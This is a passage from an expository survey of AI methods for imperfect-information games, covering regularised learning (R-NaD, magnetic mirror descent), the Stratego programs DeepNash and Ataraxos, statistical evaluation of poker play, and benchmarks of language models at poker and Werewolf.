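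Such cases seem to be unusual. Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of steps usually produce strong play even in very large games. The bigger difficulty is that each step of double oracle or fictitious play requires a new best response, and finding one in a large game is a reinforcement learning problem in itself. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the usual neural version of double oracle, trains a network for each best response.

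The neural versions of CFR avoid computing best responses, but the noise from outcome sampling makes it hard for networks to learn. ESCHER avoids this noise but has to collect its games by playing at random. Rudolph and colleagues note that random play makes it hard to cover the situations that matter.

### Regularisation and DeepNash

A different solution is to stop the cycling itself through a form of regularisation that penalises a strategy for moving too far from a reference strategy. The methods that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied also use regularisation, but only to smooth the response to accumulated payoffs. Its influence fades as the payoffs add up, whereas a penalty in every round keeps pulling the strategy back towards the reference.

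Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, works this way. It repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that a player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference strategy does. The opponent receives that penalty, so the game stays zero-sum.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their strategies settle. Unlike in the original game, learning is guaranteed to reach a single resting point.
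3. Use the resting point as the new reference.

The penalty is *η* log(*π*(*a*)/*π*ᵣ(*a*)), where *π*(*a*) is the probability of the chosen action, *π*ᵣ(*a*) is its probability under the reference, and *η* sets the strength. Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, with *η* = 0.2 and player 1 winning if the pennies match. Both players start from a reference that almost always shows heads:

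| Reference | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After one repetition | 90% | 26% |
| After two | 47% | 39% |
| After three | 48% | 50% |

The first resting point is still far from the equilibrium of 50%, because the penalty keeps it close to a bad reference. Each new reference is better, and the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game. The convergence proof does not cover the neural network that DeepNash used in Stratego, where the program approximated each resting point with a fixed number of learning steps.

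DeepNash did not search during play. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, which placed it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Overall, it won more than 97% of its games against older programs.

The Gravon result overstates how close DeepNash was to the best humans. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then, and that its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for repeated weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

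### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, put the same idea into a single update, called magnetic mirror descent. The new strategy *π*ₜ₊₁ is the *π* that maximises

Σ *π*(*a*) *q*ₜ(*a*) − *α* KL(*π*, *ρ*) − (1/*η*) KL(*π*, *π*ₜ).

KL again measures how far one strategy departs from another. The terms work as follows:

- Σ *π*(*a*) *q*ₜ(*a*) is the average payoff, where *q*ₜ(*a*) is the current value of action *a*. By itself, this term would make the program switch to a best response.
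- *α* KL(*π*, *ρ*) pulls the strategy towards a reference *ρ*, called the magnet. If the magnet chooses every action equally often, this term rewards randomness.
- (1/*η*) KL(*π*, *π*ₜ) keeps the new strategy close to the current one. A larger *η* allows a bigger step.

The solution is a simple formula. Each new probability is proportional to

[*π*ₜ(*a*) · *ρ*(*a*)^(*αη*) · *e*^(*ηq*ₜ(*a*))]^(1/(1 + *αη*)).

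With *α* = 0 and *η* = 1, this is the rule that drove the rock-paper-scissors program away from equilibrium. Changing *α* to 1, with a uniform magnet, only adds a square root before rescaling, which brings the probabilities closer together. Starting from 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, the program reaches 32%, 35% and 33% after five rounds and is within one percentage point of the equilibrium after ten.

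The magnet introduces an error if the equilibrium isn't uniform. In the version of matching pennies where two heads cost player 1 two dollars, both players should show heads 40% of the time. With *α* = 1 and a uniform magnet, player 2 settles at 49%, and exploitability is about ten cents a game. With *α* = 0.1, player 2 settles at 41% and exploitability falls below two cents.

A weaker magnet requires smaller steps, because the convergence proof holds if the step size *η* is at most *α*/*L*², where *α* is the magnet's strength and *L* depends on the size of the payoffs. A program can therefore start with a strong magnet and large steps, then reduce both. It can also move the magnet slowly towards the current strategy, much as R-NaD replaces its reference strategy.

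The proof covers games with a single simultaneous choice, and also sequential games if the method operates on sequence weights. In these cases, the method converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the game with the magnet. The version most useful for reinforcement learning applies the formula separately at every information set. It converged in experiments, but Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues did not prove that it always does.

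In four small games, this version performed about as well as CFR or better, using its latest strategy instead of an average of its strategies, but CFR+ was the strongest method. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, compared with about 200,000 for the 2021 method behind R-NaD.

### Seven algorithms on five games

Most reinforcement learning programs already contain something like these three terms. A policy gradient method adjusts a neural network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the strategy's average in the same situation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used methods, also rewards randomness and limits how far one update can change an action's probability.

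Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradients would work in imperfect-information games if researchers tuned them properly. Earlier studies had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline, and may have given it too small a reward for randomness because single-player problems need much less.

"Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games" compared three general-purpose policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four specialised methods (NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD). It tested them on Liar's Dice and on the classical and abrupt versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Dark Hex. These games are all small enough that a strategy's exploitability can be computed exactly.

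For each algorithm on each game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings, with three runs each. They then repeated the best five combinations ten times with new random seeds, to avoid rewarding lucky runs. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

The specialised methods did not outperform the general-purpose ones in any of the five games. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO found an exact equilibrium in some runs of classical Dark Hex but did poorly in most other cases. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. The three general-purpose methods performed about equally well.

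The researchers had predicted this result and tuned the rival methods themselves, so they published every run and their full code. They list several other limits:

- Four of the five games are similar to one another.
- They tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and neural CFR, although dozens exist.
- Better settings may exist outside the ranges they tried.
- They stopped after 10 million steps, while preliminary tests suggested that all the methods were still improving.

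The step limit may have hurt PSRO most, because PSRO trains a new best response at every iteration. The study is good evidence that ordinary policy gradients are a sensible first choice when training steps are limited, but it does not show which method would be best with much more training.

### Noise from random play

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports a weakness in how PPO usually measures advantages. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), combines the outcomes of a sampled game with the predictions of a second network, the critic. During training, the critic can see all the hidden information.

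Suppose player 1 chooses heads in matching pennies, and player 2, who cannot see the choice, randomises evenly. Heads and tails are equally good for player 1, so the true advantage of heads is zero. But each sampled game includes only one of player 2's possible choices, so the GAE estimate can be +1 or −1 even if the critic's predictions are perfect. If player 2 can see the coin, they always make the same reply to heads, so this noise disappears.

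Good play in imperfect-information games stays random, so the noise it causes never goes away, whereas most randomness in single-player problems is exploration that fades during training. To address this, Fan and Farina have the critic estimate a value for every action, and they average over the actions a player might have taken later instead of relying on the one the player took. With a perfect critic, the estimate in matching pennies is then exactly zero.

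On three of the benchmark games, the program was more than 15% less exploitable than tuned policy gradient methods and used about 5% more computation. In no-limit hold'em, it played a million hands against Slumbot, an established poker program, and won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with an uncertainty of 19 thousandths. This is not a decisive win, but the program used neither search nor a prepared list of bet sizes.

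The method has to add up values over all available actions, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. A dou dizhu player can have 27,472 actions available at once, so Fan and Farina split each play into smaller choices with at most 35 options each.

### Ataraxos

Ataraxos applies magnetic mirror descent to full Stratego, starting from random play and using no human games. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, row by row, and a separate move network chooses a piece and a destination on each turn. The two networks train together because each game starts from the chosen setups, and its result helps determine which setups win.

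Sokota and colleagues kept the networks separate because the two tasks benefited from different training. The setup network learned best from final results alone and needed a stronger push towards randomness. When they replaced it with random setups, the move network also played worse, because it learned to play against opponents whose pieces could be anywhere.

Ataraxos starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both, as the theory of magnetic mirror descent suggests. The regularisation pulls the move network towards a "magnet" strategy, which picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Several limits restrict the size of each update, including a penalty for departing from the strategy that generated the games. The program trains only on moves with large estimated advantages, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and, to the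 researchers' surprise, improved the final strategy.

After this training, a third network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what Ataraxos can see. This belief network trains on games between copies of the final program, where the true pieces are known. The researchers randomly switch off parts of the network during training, which helps it make predictions about people who play very differently from Ataraxos.

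To choose a move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It uses the belief network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, then lets the move network play both sides for up to 40 moves.
3. It averages the move network's predictions for the positions reached, which gives a value for each candidate.
4. It applies the magnetic mirror descent formula once, to the current decision only, and picks a move at random from the resulting probabilities.

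The search is one extra learning update, based on much better estimates than were practical in training. It takes about 1.3 seconds a move on one high-end graphics processor.

The researchers used Elo ratings to measure how much each part of the search contributes. A player rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to score about 64%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 |
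| No pull towards the magnet during search | 2174 |
| Beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2148 |
| No search | 2095 |
| No pull towards the network's own strategy during search | 1733 |

The ratings with search are uncertain by about 30 to 50 points, so the differences among the top three may be partly luck. The last row clearly shows that search without the pull towards the trained strategy makes Ataraxos play far worse than no search at all, because it chooses moves that work against an opponent with its own habits but fail against others. The design also limits how much search can help, because extra computing time can only make a single update more accurate.

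The main training run took a week on 16 H100 graphics processors and included 163 million finished games. Training the belief network took another four days on four processors, and the total cost was under $8,000. DeepNash played about 5.5 billion training games, at an estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million.

Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer 20 times over three weeks, winning 15 games, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, and had time between games to look for weaknesses. If the games had been independent, the chance of such a lopsided record against an equal player would be below 0.03%. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

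Stratego players say Ataraxos puts strong pieces near the front and its flag in a back corner more often than people do. It also makes some bluffs that people consider too risky, and its pieces are unusually hard to identify from how they move.

Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other, so they have to be compared by their results against people. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. DeepNash lost to Niemeijer in 2023, and its record at that year's championship was much weaker than Ataraxos's record two years later, although the opponents were not the same.

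The researchers used the same approach in three other games. In Barrage Stratego, they started the matches before the belief network was ready, so the program first played without search:

| Opponent | World rank | Search | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | No | 29 | 4 | 17 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | No | 36 | 2 | 12 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | No | 26 | 3 | 21 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Yes | 31 | 5 | 14 |

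Niemeijer did worse in the second match even though he had already played 50 games against the same setup network, which suggests that search helped considerably.

In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, copies of Ataraxos averaged between 24.41 with five players and 24.86 with three. They achieved a perfect score in 58% of five-player games and 90% of three-player games. Scores rose with each additional player that used search.

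In dou dizhu, Ataraxos averaged 0.199 points a game against PerfectDou, the previous best program, and 0.350 against the older DouZero. Without search, it averaged 0.152 and 0.286. Fan and Farina, who both worked on Ataraxos, report the same 0.152 and 0.286 for their own program, so these are probably results for the same network rather than independent confirmation.

### The Generals.io agent

In June 2026 Straka and colleagues released a program for one-on-one Generals.io that uses even simpler training. It trains only against its own latest version, learns with PPO, and receives a reward based only on whether it wins or loses. Their 2025 program had first imitated human experts, then earned extra rewards for intermediate goals and trained against several opponents.

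The new program needed one form of help at the start, because two random players on a full-size map almost never find each other's base and so give it nothing to learn from. The researchers first placed the bases two to six steps apart and widened the gap in five stages, moving to the next stage once the program could win 60% of its games against a random player.

After a week of training on four graphics processors, the program played on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Against the two highest-rated humans, it won 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first result is almost certainly not due to luck. The second is weaker evidence, because a player has a 3.2% chance of winning at least 32 of 50 games against an equal opponent. The program also beat its 2025 predecessor 22–1, and the only loss came from a connection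 failure.

The two teams tested some of the same ingredients:

| Ingredient | Ataraxos | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|
| Playing with an average of the network's recent weights | Similar or better play, and less variation between runs | Better by 65 Elo points on average after the early stages |
| Training only on moves with large advantages | Faster rounds, and more learned per game | Faster rounds, but about the same learned per game |
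| Penalty for departing from the previous strategy | Included | Left out, with no loss of stability |
| Gradually reducing update size and regularisation | Important | Used, but the exact schedule made little difference |
| Search during play | Better by 123 Elo points | Not used |

The results on schedules conflict less than they seem to. Sokota and colleagues tested what happens without any gradual reduction. Straka and colleagues compared three ways of reducing the same quantities, with only one run of each, and suspect that the range matters more than the shape of the curve. PPO itself also limits the size of each update, so the Generals.io agent still had some protection against sudden changes after they removed the penalty.

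The Generals.io agent has no belief network but seems to have learned something similar. The researchers divided the map into 64 patches and examined where parts of the agent's network directed their attention. After the players had met but before the enemy base was visible, one part focused on the base's patch on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. On 79% of turns, its focus was within one patch of the base. The researchers did not test whether the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

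## Measuring strength, and how language models perform

A poker player can make every decision correctly and still lose the match, so a single result is weaker evidence of skill than in chess.

Poker players usually measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's win rate at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.05 per hand. The number of hands needed to detect that edge depends on how much results vary from hand to hand.

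Provost and colleagues' program, GTO Wizard AI, computes a near-equilibrium strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. If 4.1 is the standard error, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 0.041 × √150,000, or about 16 big blinds. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, give a significance level of 99.98% for Libratus's win over four professionals, which implies a similar standard deviation of about 14 big blinds.

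After *n* hands, the standard error of the average is 16/√*n*. For an edge of 0.05 to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors,

*n* = (1.96 × 16 / 0.05)² ≈ 390,000 hands.

Even then, the better player has a 50% chance of passing the threshold, because the measured edge is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To raise that chance to 80%, the true edge must equal 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 800,000 hands, or 4,000 hours of play at 200 hands an hour. In a match of 1,000 hands, the better player would finish behind about 46% of the time.

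Testing language models over many hands is expensive. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands at its highest reasoning setting. At that price, 800,000 hands would cost about $306,000.

### Narrow margins and circular results

Good players add to the luck in a game by randomising their play. A Stratego player who bluffs at the right frequency will sometimes bluff at the wrong moment and lose. Sokota and colleagues explain that competent players therefore beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess. A player who wins 55% of games needs to play about 780 games for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant advantage.

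Ataraxos won 26 games and lost 21 in its first Barrage Stratego match against Pim Niemeijer. A player equal to Niemeijer would do at least that well in more than a quarter of such matches. The evidence for Ataraxos's strength in Barrage comes from all four of its matches together.

Head-to-head results can also form a cycle, so that a program's ranking depends on which opponents it faces. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament has four programs, one that always throws rock, one that always throws paper, and two that always throw scissors. Rock wins the tournament because it beats two opponents and loses to one. If one of the scissors programs switches to rock, paper wins instead. Rudolph and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on a common set of opponents and so often cannot compare results from different papers.

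### Testing with a best response

Exploitability does not depend on who enters a tournament. Once a program's strategy is fixed, the opponent faces a one-player problem. A computer can solve it by working backwards through the game tree and choosing the best action at each of the opponent's information sets. Li and Huang note that this takes one pass over the tree per player, about as much work as one round of a solver that stores its strategy in tables. The result is the most that any opponent can win on average. But the computation has to cover the whole game, and no-limit hold'em and Stratego are too large for that.

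In larger games, researchers can look for a good attacker instead of the best one. An attacker's average winnings, with seats alternated, are a lower bound on exploitability because a best response would win at least as much. One attacker is the local best response, the short-sighted test that won more than three big blinds per hand from each of four strong poker programs of the 2010s but lost to DeepStack. Another is a trained best response, which learns to beat the fixed program through reinforcement learning.

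Those four programs were therefore highly exploitable. Competition matches are unlikely to reveal such weaknesses, because few entrants look for them.

Only a successful attack is conclusive, because it proves that a weakness exists. DeepStack's win against the attack could mean that the program was hard to exploit or that the attack was too simple.

### Removing luck from the results

Players can cancel some of the luck by playing the same deals twice with the seats swapped. The University of Alberta used this format to test its poker program Polaris against pairs of professionals, with each professional receiving the cards that Polaris held against the other. The university's *The Second Man-Machine* describes an exhibition in which Bryce Paradis lost $208,000 and Victor Acosta won $194,500. The match was a draw because their combined loss of $13,500 was less than the 25 small bets needed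 to declare a winner, although either result alone would have looked decisive.

Some luck remains in duplicate matches because two players may bet differently with the same cards, and the hands then play out differently. A single human cannot play the same deals twice, because they would remember them.

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, instead estimates how much luck affected each hand and subtracts it. It needs an estimated value for each situation that could have arisen. After each deal, it subtracts

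(value after the actual deal) − (average value over all possible deals).

In Kuhn poker, player 1 averages −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, for an overall average of −1/18. Drawing the king is therefore worth 7/6 + 1/18 = 11/9 chips of luck. If player 1 then wins one chip, the corrected result is 1 − 11/9 = −2/9. Drawing the jack is worth −1 + 1/18 = −17/18, so losing one chip with it gives a corrected result of −1 + 17/18 = −1/18.

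The corrections for the three cards are 11/9, −5/18 and −17/18, which average zero. They would still average zero if the estimated values were wrong, because AIVAT compares each estimate with the average of the same estimates. Poor estimates leave more noise in the results but do not favour either player.

AIVAT makes similar corrections for the tested program's own random choices, if the evaluator knows their probabilities. It also averages over the cards the program might have held. Suppose the program is player 1 in Kuhn poker, bets with every king and a third of its jacks, and is called by an opponent holding the queen. The program wins two chips with the king and loses two with the jack. The opponent cannot see the program's card, so it would have called either way. After this bet, the program has the king three quarters of the time, so AIVAT starts from a score of 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2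 = 1 chip, whichever card the program actually held.

*AIVAT* (2016) reports that the method reduced the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. The example would then need about 80,000 hands instead of 800,000. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports a similar reduction of 68% over a million games of no-limit hold'em, and that the method worked even better for DeepStack.

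The correction can reverse the apparent result of a match. Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus lost chips overall in its 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. Its reported win came from the corrected results.

Kim and Sandholm also show how an evaluator could abuse this power. They tuned the estimated values using the hands from that match. When they tuned the values to minimise variance, every player appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. When they tuned for statistical significance instead, they could make Pluribus appear either to have won or to have lost, with *p*-values below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ in both cases. The original Pluribus analysis did not do this, but the experiment shows why evaluators must fix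 the values before they see the results.

In the same paper, Kim and Sandholm give less weight to hands whose estimated values are uncertain. This weighting reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it can introduce a bias that ordinary AIVAT does not have.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Evaluators can also mislead themselves by using the results so far to decide when to stop. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator fixes the number of hands in advance. Someone who checks it throughout the match and stops at the first favourable result has many more chances to be wrong. When Li and colleagues simulated this with no real difference in strength, stopping this way produced a false positive 61% of the time.

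AV-AIVAT combines AIVAT with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An evaluator can therefore stop the match at any time. AV-AIVAT can also improve its estimated values during a match, but it corrects each hand using only values estimated from earlier hands.

The researchers applied it to 71,439 hands of no-limit hold'em played by 15 combinations of language models and settings. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. The saving in hands depended on the type of confidence sequence:

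- One type has a guarantee that becomes exact only as the number of hands grows. Without AIVAT, it needed a median of 74 times as many hands.
- The other type has a guarantee that holds for any number of hands. Without AIVAT, it needed only 1.37 times as many.

The stricter type gains so little because it has to allow for the largest possible corrected payoff, *B*, however rare. After *t* hands, its margin of error is at least 4*B* ln(40)/*t*. If *B* were 200 big blinds, reaching a margin of one big blind would take about 2,950 hands even if the results did not vary. Li and colleagues proved a bound on corrected payoffs for Leduc but not for no-limit hold'em, so even the stricter type has no proven guarantee in no-limit hold'em.

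The figure of 74 is also for a margin of one big blind per hand, or 100 big blinds per 100 hands. That margin is too coarse to distinguish the best language models from a player who always folds. In the researchers' simulation, the first type of sequence detected a smaller edge, 10 big blinds per 100 hands, within 5,000 hands 81% of the time.

### What a match against a champion shows

These statistical methods assume that the players' strategies stay the same, but a human champion learns during a match. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that Ataraxos's 20 Stratego games against Niemeijer were far from independent.

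Dependence between games can mislead in either direction. A champion who finds a weakness will do better in later games, so the overall score may understate how strong the program was at first. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought Niemeijer's chance to adapt put Ataraxos at a large disadvantage. But if a champion tries the same bad plan in several games, those games are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

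If Ataraxos never had more than an even chance of winning the next game, whatever had happened in the earlier ones, it would win 15 or more of 20 games at most 2.1% of the time. This holds even if the games are not independent. Ataraxos's result is therefore good evidence that it was the favourite in at least some of the games.

The match is much weaker evidence that Ataraxos has no serious weakness, because Niemeijer had only 20 games to find one. A program trained to attack a fixed strategy can play millions.

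### Language models against a near-equilibrium player

Researchers have tested general-purpose language models at poker against near-equilibrium programs and against one another. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, so the results do not show how well the strongest models of December 2026 play.

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The models received a text description of each hand and had no calculators or other tools. The table shows some of the results after AIVAT's corrections, in big blinds per 100 hands:

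| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 ± 4.3 |

OpenAI's models improved from −136 to −16 in less than three years. But every model lost, and the best lost about three times as much as a strong professional usually wins. The differences among the top three models are smaller than the uncertainty, so their order could be due to luck.

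Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair.

The models also randomised too little. When an opponent raised before the first shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could then fold to its raises unless they had a strong hand. Provost and colleagues think the models choose the best action for the hand they have, without accounting for how they would play the other hands they might hold.

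GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it gains little from such predictable play. Its winnings are a lower bound on how exploitable the models are, and an opponent who studied the models could probably win much more.

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, suggest that models know the principles of poker but often apply the wrong one. Their system, PokerSkill, uses fixed rules to classify each situation, such as the type of hand and the pattern of earlier bets. It then gives the model relevant advice from a library written by expert players and limits the model to reasonable actions. The library covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand. Results against GTO Wizard AI improved considerably:

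| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |

PokerSkill runs no solver during play, but it draws on strategy that people learned largely by studying solvers, and its library includes tables of how often to play each starting hand. The improvement therefore reflects human expertise as well as the models' own reasoning. All three versions lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. That does not show that they would beat Slumbot, because in poker player A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C can beat A.

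### Language models against one another

Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind helped launch, has models play one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models at two-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats the second time, for 900,000 hands in all. During each session of 100 hands, the models could see the full history, including cards their opponent had folded, which gave them a chance to adapt.

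GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and was the only model to beat every opponent. OpenAI's o3 was second with 29.7, and Grok 4 was third with 27.1. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places higher. GPT-5.2 also had the highest rating in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-player tables.

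The scores depend heavily on which models took part. GPT-5 mini's losses added an average of 10.5 to the other nine models' scores. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only two other models.

Three of the models also appear in Provost and colleagues' tests, where they finished in a different order:

| Model | Against nine other models | Against GTO Wizard AI |
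|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 ± 7.5 |

When an opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro re-raised 6% of the time and folded 44% of the time. Re-raising as often as Grok 4 did probably wins more from opponents who fold too often than from a near-equilibrium player. But style may not explain the whole difference in results, because the tests also used different stack sizes and prompts, and the uncertainty against GTO Wizard AI is large.

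Game Arena also includes Werewolf, a game of deception played in conversation. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to eliminate a suspect. The other six players include a seer, who can learn players' identities, and a doctor, who can protect someone at night.

A model's chance of winning depends on its role and its teammates, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated its skill in each role separately over 31,472 games. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came first and second and did well in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the seer, perhaps because they struggled to share what they knew without arousing suspicion. Kelly (2026) says in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the Gemini models could spot contradictions between what players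 claimed and how they voted.

Gemini 3 Pro also led the chess rankings but came eighth of ten at poker, so skill at one game did not reliably carry over to another. The Werewolf ratings are based only on games between models and do not show how well the models would play against experienced people.

### Models that write programs

A language model can also write a program to play the game instead of choosing each move itself. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker bots and improve them over five stages, then entered the bots in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's bots did best. Bots from the stronger models tended to be balanced or aggressive, while those from the weaker models were more defensive.

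Alternatively, the model can write a simulator of the game for a planner to use. It also writes a function that takes one player's observations and returns hidden states that could explain them. In poker, for example, the function would return hands the opponent might hold. A planner such as Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search then samples from these states and tries out moves in the simulator.

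This leaves the record-keeping to ordinary code, which would prevent mistakes such as forgetting which cards the player holds. But the function that infers hidden states can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If it returns only legal poker hands but leaves out the ones an opponent would bluff with, the planner will fold too often. And if the planner solves each sampled state as if nothing were hidden, it will have the same faults as other forms of determinization, even with a perfect simulator.
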